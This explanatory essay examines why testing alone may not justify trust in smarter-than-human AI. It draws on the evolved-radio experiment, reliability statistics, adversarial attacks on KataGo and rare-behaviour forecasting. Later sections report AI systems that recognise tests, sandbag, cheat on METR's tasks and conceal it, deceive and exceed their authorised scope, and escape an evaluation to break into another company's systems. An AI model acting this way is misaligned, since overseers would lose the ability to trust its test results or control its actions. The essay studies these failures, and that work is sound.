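# Formal Understanding and Testing: What It Means to Know Why a Smarter-than-Human System Will Solve the Intended Problem

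## The claim that testing is not enough

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) claim that even extensive testing will not justify trust in a smarter-than-human system unless its makers also understand why it should work. Their research agenda for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, calls for a formal understanding of such systems. This means an exact statement of the problem the makers want the system to solve, and an exact account of why the system they built should solve it. A smarter-than-human system is an AI system whose general reasoning exceeds that of people, so it may make plans its makers would never have thought of.

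Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote the agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2016) described itself as a Berkeley research nonprofit that seeks a more formal understanding of smarter-than-human systems and their safety requirements. When Soares became executive director in June 2015, he counted three people on the research team. Agent foundations, the field in the agenda's title, tries to work out the basic concepts and mathematics of agents before anyone has a practical design for a very capable one. An agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it in pursuit of goals. The field's largest part, highly reliable agent design, seeks complete and principled descriptions of good reasoning and decision-making.

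### A circuit that turned out to be a radio

The agenda's main argument starts from an electronics experiment. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 conference paper by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally get the timing from a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip and add expense when placed outside it, so Layzell wanted an oscillator without them.

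He left the design to a genetic algorithm, a search method that starts from random candidates, scores each one, and makes the next generation by recombining and slightly altering the high scorers. The candidates were real circuits. For each trial, a computer set the switches on a purpose-built board to wire ten transistors together in a new way, then measured the output. The board had about 1,500 switches (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, 2003).

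The target frequency was 25 kilohertz. Layzell's preliminary runs rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of a genuine oscillation, and they got nowhere, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for a strong output signal even when the signal was just noise. The score became

fitness = a + k × (L / H) × (T − |T − f|)

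where a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency, L and H the lowest and highest of twenty frequency readings, T the target and k a constant. The ratio L / H rewards a steady frequency, and the last factor peaks when the frequency is right. At 60 hertz and below only the amplitude counted, so that mains hum could not pass for an oscillation. The twenty readings came 100 microseconds apart, which means that each circuit's score rested on about two milliseconds of behaviour.

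Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. Their output was faint (10 to 50 millivolts), and its frequency kept changing. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" these circuits were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, and that the signals held steady just long enough to earn a good score. The printed tracks on the board worked as an aerial, and an open switch supplied the very high input impedance that such a receiver needs.

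The circuits also depended on other things in the room. Some of the genuine oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that used his oscilloscope as a path to ground, so they worked while he was measuring them and stopped when he unplugged it.

In a 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares imagined someone testing the algorithm at length on a virtual board that had every feature the tester thought relevant. The tester would see no sign of trouble, because the virtual tracks would not carry radio signals. Bird and Layzell explain that people who write a simulation include only the aspects of the environment they think matter, since otherwise the computation becomes intractable. The simulation would therefore contain the radio route only if somebody had already thought of it.

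The retellings differ somewhat from the original experiment. The essay for MIRI says the algorithm avoided the board's built-in capacitors, but Layzell had deliberately supplied none. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a companion to the agenda, also states that on a simulated board the search would have evolved an oscillating circuit. The original paper gives some reason to doubt this, because when the experimenters simulated their circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have, the circuits failed to oscillate. A simulated board could therefore mislead in two ways, since it would exclude the radio solution and might also reject circuits that worked on the bench. Neither correction weakens the point about testing, and the second probably strengthens it.

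A more serious objection to the example is that a test exposed the radio. The experimenters looked at the real board with a second instrument and saw that the score was misleading. This is a point in favour of testing, at least in the real setting and with a measure other than the one the search is maximising. But they found out afterwards, and the delay did no harm. They were pleased with the radio and made it the subject of their paper. The agenda is about systems for which its authors think finding out afterwards may be too late.

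### From the circuit to the argument

Soares and Fallenstein first note that a process searching for high-scoring solutions in the real world can use anything there, including things its makers' simplified model leaves out. The evolved radio came from a crude search over arrangements of ten transistors. A system with general intelligence at or above the human level would search over plans, with far more to draw on, and they expect that some of those plans could be beyond anything the programmers have experienced or can imagine. It is hard to see how anyone would deliberately write a test for such a plan.

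Soares and Fallenstein also argue that the surprises could be catastrophic if the system is not aligned with human interests. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. As Soares remembered it, Stuart Russell, co-author of a well-known AI textbook, suggested the term "AI alignment". Soares and Fallenstein argue that the result could be worse than a malfunction because more resources help with nearly any goal. In their view, a capable system with the wrong goal would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it.

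Most software becomes reliable because people use it, it fails, and programmers repair it. This method works as long as the failures are survivable and the repairs succeed. In a 2017 talk at Google, available as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares explained why he would not rely on it for a smarter-than-human system, which he compared to a space probe. Engineers can send a probe new software only while its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs updates are all working. They cannot fix a fault in any of those parts. He thought the makers of a smarter-than-human system could likewise improve it after release only if the parts that permit improvement worked.

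Someone who expects advanced systems to stay easy to switch off, or who expects harm to come a little at a time, could therefore accept everything the agenda claims about search and still conclude that testing plus repair is good enough. The oscillator cannot settle that disagreement because, although it is evidence that search exploits what designers overlook, it isn't evidence of how bad the results will be when the system doing the searching is much more capable.

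Given both premises, Soares and Fallenstein conclude that even extensive testing is insufficient if it is accompanied only by a "gut-level intuition" that the system will continue to work outside the test environment. Test results cover only the cases that somebody ran. Extending them to deployment, the use of the system in the world, requires a further premise that the system will keep behaving the same way, and Soares and Fallenstein want better support for that premise than a feeling.

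### The two parts of a formal understanding

According to the agenda, having that reason requires the makers to understand precisely what problem they intend the system to solve, and precisely why the practical system they will run can be expected to solve that abstract problem.

Layzell's experiment falls short on both counts. The radio circuits illustrate the first. The intended problem was a steady 25-kilohertz oscillation, but the score also rewarded amplified noise, and the search found circuits that scored well without producing that oscillation. The ten successful runs better illustrate the second. Their circuits did oscillate at the right frequency, but Bird and Layzell found it difficult to clarify how they worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%, so the test scores were not enough to show that manufactured copies would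 work.

The second part of the definition includes the word *practical* because any system people can run on a hard problem will depend on heuristics, which are methods that usually work but do not guarantee the right answer. Understanding a heuristic, in the agenda's sense, means knowing why it should usually work on this problem, which requires a statement of the problem to compare the heuristic with.

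In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought researchers could start on only the first part, stating the problem exactly, because it is a theoretical task. The second part, explaining why a practical smarter-than-human system works, has to wait until people have developed such systems. They also expected the first part to help with the second, since a full description of the problem would supply the concepts for judging heuristics, much as the idea of a game tree did for computer chess. The agenda therefore consists largely of open questions about what good reasoning and good decisions are, and contains very little about how to build anything.

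Engineers have two older questions about a similar problem. "Are we building the system right?" is about whether a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. "Are we building the right system?" is about whether the specification describes what people actually wanted. Payroll software may follow its specification exactly and still pay everyone the wrong amount because whoever wrote the specification misunderstood the tax rules. Layzell's score was a loose specification, and the radio circuits met it well but were the wrong system.

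The first part of a formal understanding concerns whether people are building the right system. In ordinary engineering, they settle that question mostly by talking to the customer. Soares and Fallenstein regard it as an open research problem for a general agent that learns about the world and acts in it, because existing theory did not yet define good performance for such an agent.

Computer science already has a discipline for the other question, whether the program meets its specification. Program verification uses mathematical proof to check programs. Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial" to the design of extremely reliable programs, but they leave it out of their topics, primarily because an active community was already studying it. They wanted problems that people could make progress on, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody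 could safely hand over to an AI system.

### What the claim does not say

In his essay for MIRI, Soares calls extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient", and he asks for an understanding of how the search process works in addition to the test data. He grants that trial and error had led to many useful applications of the AI of the time. But he objects to relying on testing alone for a superintelligent agent, for which he wants an unusually high level of confidence before online testing begins.

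In their agenda, Soares and Fallenstein take mistakes in early AI systems to be inevitable, and one of their three main challenges is to design an agent that will help its programmers improve it. In his 2015 question-and-answer session, Soares explained that people are bad at getting software right on the first try. Two years later, in the Google talk, he said that parts of a smarter-than-human system have to work perfectly on the first real deployment. The two statements are compatible if those parts are the ones that make later correction possible, as the space-probe comparison suggests. Even so, the standard is very high, and nobody knew how to design components that would meet it.

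Proof has a smaller place in the argument than the word "formal" might suggest. The definition requires an explanation of why the makers can *expect* the system to solve the problem, not a theorem that it will. Soares's essay for MIRI uses probability theory as its model. He observes that nobody tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner, yet the theory helps people work out where an algorithm will succeed and when it could fail. It also lets them check whether the algorithm's starting assumptions give some possibility a probability of zero, in which case the algorithm can never learn that the possibility is real. The agenda does suggest that an AI system may need something akin to formal verification when it judges potentially dangerous changes to itself, but that most of its reasoning would be looser and probabilistic.

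The claim allows that people can build what they do not understand. Soares and Fallenstein accept that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to reach superintelligence, but they think it unlikely that anyone could then align the result. This is a prediction about systems that did not exist when they wrote, and they support it by argument and analogy. It also leads them to hold that certain theoretical insights must come before the system. Someone could accept the two-part definition and still reject this further claim.

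Even that further claim covers only some of the theory. According to the agenda, early smarter-than-human systems will take over part of the research if people can trust their work, so people first need only the theory required to build a minimal system that is generally intelligent and reliable.

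## What passing tests shows about later behaviour

If a system passes every one of n test cases, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it can plausibly fail. Passing them all cannot show that the system never fails.

Let p be the probability that the system fails on any one case, so that it passes with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that the result on one has no bearing on the next, the system passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

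(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n when n is large.

Ten thousand clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.03%, which would produce 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. To promise less than one expected failure over those uses, a developer has to push the bound on the failure rate below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million clean trials. In general, this promise requires about three times as many clean trials as there will be uses.

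The true failure rate could be far below the bound, or zero, but ten thousand trials without a failure can't distinguish a perfect system from one that fails once in a million cases. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test cases come up in the same proportions as the cases in later use, that the system stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure.

### Reliability beyond the reach of tests

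Decades ago, aircraft engineers faced the problem of inferring later behaviour from tests. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this requirement leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

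In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test such a requirement. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

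Programmers repair the bugs that tests find, and the trend of improvement might substitute for the centuries of testing that would otherwise be needed. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating this trend with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell to 0.08% per input after programmers removed six bugs. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second would need a rate of about 3 in 10^15. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and the last one would take an average of 340,000 years of running to appear.

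Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures.

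They also put the basic problem in a form that does not depend on the 5% convention. Suppose an observer starts out with no idea of a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their way of representing ignorance, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9% chance of another 10,000. In the earlier example, the same formula gives a chance of about one in 10,000 that 10,000 trials without failure will be followed by 100 million uses without failure. Littlewood and Strigini grant that people can argue about how best to represent ignorance, but they do not think such arguments can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

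An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can reach a much stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. In one example, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. This result comes from statistics and makes no assumption about intelligence, but it is quite close to what Soares and Fallenstein say about smarter-than-human systems. If the required reliability is high enough, most of the grounds for trust have to come from something other than the test results.

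A good track record gives little assurance. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, that probability is 6/7, so the next attempt still has a one-in-seven chance of failing.

Very reliable systems may still exist, but there is a limit to what anyone can know about their reliability before they have been in use for a long time. Telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed numerical ceilings that others had attributed to them. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubt had shifted to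 other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results were trustworthy.

A developer can put millions of questions to a language model, a system trained to produce text, far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can fly millions of hours. So the number of trials is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, at least for short tasks. But a person or another program has to judge the answers correctly, and the questions have to resemble the ones people will ask.

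### When use differs from testing

A difference between the cases met in testing and those met in deployment is called a distribution shift. The bound survives a limited shift. Write P(x) for the probability of drawing case x in testing, Q(x) for its probability in use, and f(x) for the probability that the system fails on it. Suppose no case is more than r times likelier in use than in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ r P(x) for every x. Then

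failure rate in use = Σ Q(x) f(x) ≤ r Σ P(x) f(x) = r × failure rate in testing

and the bound grows from about 3/n to about 3r/n. With 10,000 clean trials and r = 100, the permitted failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%, or from 30,000 failures in 100 million uses to 3 million. Once r passes about 3,300 the bound exceeds 100% and says nothing at all.

Some cases may have no chance of appearing in the tests. No value of r covers them, because r times zero is zero. If they make up 1% of use, the system could fail on every one of them, a million times in 100 million uses, and no amount of the same kind of testing would reveal it. For example, tests on a simulated board without radio waves could never have revealed the evolved radio.

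The factor r describes the worst case, and it applies in full only if the failures occur exactly on the inputs that are more common in use than in the tests. Often they do not, and then the old bound is roughly right. A tester who knows the users well may also have good reason to think that r is small. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to characterise the stress an environment puts on software, and so nobody knew how to work out reliability in one environment from a figure measured in another. One should also expect the worst case when somebody is looking for the failures.

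### A champion that loses to a weak player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it in 2022. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and it chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Users measure the size of this search in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

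Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. The first version won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. After the team added a rule against early passing, that adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. The team then trained a new adversary against the defended program, and it found a different method. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's own estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99%, and it often collapses only one move before the capture.

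The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. The team's own Go expert learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later networks and tried two more defences. In one, they trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds.

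| KataGo version attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% (50 games) | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| May 2024, newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
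| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows come from different adversaries, so the rise from 47% to 65% does not mean that the defence got worse. The defences did help. Adversaries' win rates at high search are lower than against the original, and the nine-round version lost only a few per cent of its games to the attacks it had trained against. New adversaries still beat it, and the one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that too. Another adversary exploited a new weakness that does not involve a ring, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

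For the bound, this means that KataGo's results against ordinary opponents, however numerous, are weak evidence of how it will play against an opponent who steers towards positions that ordinary play rarely reaches. The results of the defences are probably more troubling. After each round of repair, the program passed the old test, but this was poor evidence of how it would handle slightly different attacks that human players find just as easy to answer.

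Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: KataGo's average play far exceeds human ability, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which weakness to fix. One could also reply that most users of most systems are not attackers, and that the ordinary bound may be close to the truth for them. This is a fair point about accidents, but it is less reassuring if the system itself searches for unusual plans, the case that worries Soares and Fallenstein.

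### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

The 3/n bound uses only whether the system passed each test. Testers can often learn more from a language model. A model may give different answers to the same question, so each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer, and a tester can measure that probability even when the first answer was fine. A bad answer once in a thousand attempts is a warning sign, but a pass-or-fail test would usually miss it.

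Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, built a forecasting method on this idea. They choose a behaviour to avoid, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and call the probability that a query produces it the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method therefore estimates the highest elicitation probability among many more queries than anyone has tested.

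The tester measures the elicitation probability p of each of, say, 1,000 queries and converts it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. The tester then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed it. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, which the tester converts back into a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of very different distributions take one of three standard shapes, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution.

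Suppose, for example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. On the fitted line, the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the probability rises to 10^−2.67 (about 0.2%) for the worst query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78 (about 1.7%) for the worst in 100,000. A tester who saw no bad answer in 1,000 queries would then have reason to expect bad answers at a larger scale.

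Jones and colleagues tested the method on language models from Anthropic, where most of them worked. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for these forecasts, 72% did. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst.

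They also tried the method on choices that might indicate bad goals. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for a model, each giving it a job and a personality, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer amounted to seeking power or avoiding being switched off. They then tried to forecast how often the instructions would lead the model to pick that answer, using only samples in which it never did. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

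These results show that a small sample can carry more information about rare failures than the 3/n bound uses, but the method needs extra assumptions. The sample must be large enough for its top ten queries to lie on the straight part of the curve, and deployment queries must come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, so their results don't cover cases like KataGo's. Their largest simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the test, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend that far, but checking it would have cost too much.

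The method also requires somebody to define the bad behaviour before measuring how likely it is. It can forecast how often a model will do something its developers already worry about, but even with a larger sample, it can't measure the elicitation probability of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A system that can recognise a test could behave well there and differently elsewhere, so its clean record would show only how it behaves in tests. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the cars' software detected the official test and switched to a low-emission mode. People wrote that software on purpose, but the same result can arise without anyone intending it. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to weed out fast replicators by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly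 during those episodes and fast in all the others.

Both examples come from *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* by Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), who work through the statistics. They imagine a company that thinks its new coding assistant is as likely as not to be misaligned, which here means that it would put security holes into people's code once it was in use. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no holes. After release, people use it 10,000 times.

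Suppose a misaligned assistant puts in holes at random, in 1% of tasks. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a clean run would lower the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000. Now suppose a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use. It would pass every test, just as an aligned assistant would, so a clean run would leave the odds even, whether it covered 1,000 tests or a million.

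The intermediate case is more encouraging. If the assistant cannot tell tests from use, it has to pick one rate p for both. Say that it gains one point for each hole in real use and nothing if the company does not release it. Its expected gain is then

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000 × p

which is largest when p = 1/1,001. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it puts in about ten holes over the 10,000 uses. The test catches most misaligned assistants and forces the rest to behave well nearly all the time. By Bayes' rule, though, a clean run lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%, which is far from the 1 in 20,000 that the naive calculation gave.

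Kovařík and colleagues then let the assistant occasionally see a decisive clue. If the clues mostly appear in tests, it can treat their absence as a sign of real use, so it may misbehave in an ordinary-looking test and get caught. If they mostly appear in real use, its best plan may be to behave well until it sees one, in which case it never fails a test and adding more tests doesn't help. The earlier bound also fails here, because the clue is part of the case and the tests could never draw a case that contains a genuine sign of deployment.

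The argument applies only if a system acts as if it were pursuing a goal in the world and planning around the test. The system need not be conscious or have intentions in any deep sense. As of mid-2025, the evidence on how far existing systems meet this condition was mixed. Kovařík and colleagues described scores on benchmarks of situational awareness (a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in) as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive", and expected them to rise steadily.

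In one reported case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 received a biology test and a document stating that a high score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model first planned to give some wrong answers, then noted that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour. It submitted the correct answers. The outcome was good, but if the written reasoning is a fair guide, the suspicion of being tested changed the result, so the result is weak evidence of what the model would have done without it.

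Kovařík and colleagues regard it as an open question whether people will always be able to make tests that no system can distinguish from real use, though some expect so. They also regard it as unproven that testing is bound to become useless for superintelligent systems. More capable AI will help people build realistic tests, but it will also be better at spotting unrealistic ones, and nobody knows which effect will grow faster. Their models imply that a developer who relies on a capable system's clean test results also needs evidence that the system could not recognise the tests, which the results themselves cannot provide.

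### Tests too easy or too easy to cheat

Some tests are meant to show what a system cannot do. A developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. That argument depends on the model failing tasks it really tried to complete. A model that recognises every test may fail some on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, though any success still proves that it has the ability.

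METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to hide what it had done.

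The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. A third treatment gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to a summary by Tabbit (2026). The Decoder reports that METR considered none of the values reliable.

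Two separate problems produced this spread. First, the longest tasks in the set take a person about a day, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours describes work longer than any the model was tested on. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the highest figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its own test. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, and the next model may exceed their range too.

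The other problem is cheating, which longer tasks would not remove. METR can count a cheating attempt as a failure only if it detects the cheating, so the 11.3-hour figure is too high if some went undetected. The figure could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. More data will not settle how to score a forbidden shortcut, because that depends on what the tester wanted to know.

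### What a failed test shows

By the formula at the start of this section, if a system fails on 1% of cases, 300 independent trials have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. For a fault that appears once in a thousand cases, 3,000 trials give the same chance. Testing is therefore an efficient way to find common faults, and a single genuine failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, however good the theory behind that claim.

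Deliberate search is also a form of testing, and it can reveal much more than random trials. Years of public use did not expose KataGo's weakness, but a program trained to look for weaknesses found it. Jones and colleagues note that search can still miss failures by looking in the wrong place, or find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them.

OpenAI acted on a failed test when it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, a decision it announced on 28 September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. It was also better at finishing complex work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug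 on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

The public accounts are based on an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* and give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short of OpenAI's standard. Still, the case counts in favour of testing. Although nobody had a theory of why the model behaved as it did, the tests revealed a fault that led OpenAI to withdraw a more capable product weeks before its launch.

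Testing can itself cause harm. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soares and Fallenstein's worry about failures that come too late to repair usually concerns deployment, but a capable enough system could cause such a failure during testing.

OpenAI also had no explanation for the failed tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. KataGo's developers also trained their program on failures that others had found. It then passed the old tests, but new adversaries still beat it. Knowing why GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests would make it easier to interpret the result if a successor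 passes them.

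## Stating the problem the system is meant to solve

To explain why a system works, its makers first need an exact statement of what would count as working. In chess, the rule for checkmate provides much of that statement. A general agent has to learn about a world that its makers cannot fully describe, so the statement must cover many possible worlds. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, divides this statement into three questions: which environments the agent might face, how to score its performance in each, and how much weight each environment should carry in the total.

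### A complete statement for prediction

Ray Solomonoff answered all three questions in 1964 for an agent that only makes predictions. Each turn, the agent receives one bit from its environment and outputs a probability that the next bit will be a 1.

Any computer program that prints a string of bits counts as a possible environment. Formally, these programs are Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory, so the possible environments include every world that a computer could simulate.

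The score for each turn is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the bit that actually came. If A_t is the probability it gave to a 1 on turn t, and M_t is the bit that environment M produced, the total is

S(A, M) = Σ [M_t log A_t + (1 − M_t) log(1 − A_t)]

Since M_t is either 0 or 1, only one of the two terms is nonzero on each turn. With natural logarithms, an agent loses about 0.1 points if it gives the right bit a 90% chance, 0.7 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

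The remaining choice is how to weight the environments. If one environment had all the weight, the best agent would have that environment built in and would not need to learn anything. Solomonoff's weighting gives a program n bits long weight 2^(−n), so every program counts but short ones count more. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so each long program has to count for less. The agent's final score is the weighted sum of its scores against all the programs.

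The ideal solution to this problem is Solomonoff induction. It starts with every program at its initial weight, discards a program as soon as its output conflicts with the observed bits, and predicts the next bit by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. Suppose the agent has seen 010101, and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, and the other is 15 bits long and prints those six bits and then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the agent gives the next bit a 32/33 chance (about 97%) of being a 0.

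Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the bits, the procedure's predictions converge on the true probabilities. Nobody can run the procedure, because it involves infinitely many programs and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will ever print another bit. But it specifies exactly what a good predictor is meant to do.

### Adding actions and rewards

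Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave a similar statement for agents that also act, building on work that Marcus Hutter had published in 2000. After comparing psychologists' definitions of intelligence, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure of it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

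- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives along with the observation.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
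- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a complexity of 10 therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20.
- Σ adds up the results over all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to say "one" every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, "none" or "two" may be better. The sum includes both versions of the game, with suitably scaled rewards. An agent that keeps count of the results and adapts can do well in both, while one that always says "one" does well only with fair coins.

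Which of two agents earns more reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often deal with this by shrinking later rewards at a fixed rate. If each turn's delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, for example, the agent effectively plans about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want their measure to depend on such a number, so they required the total reward in each environment to stay within 1.

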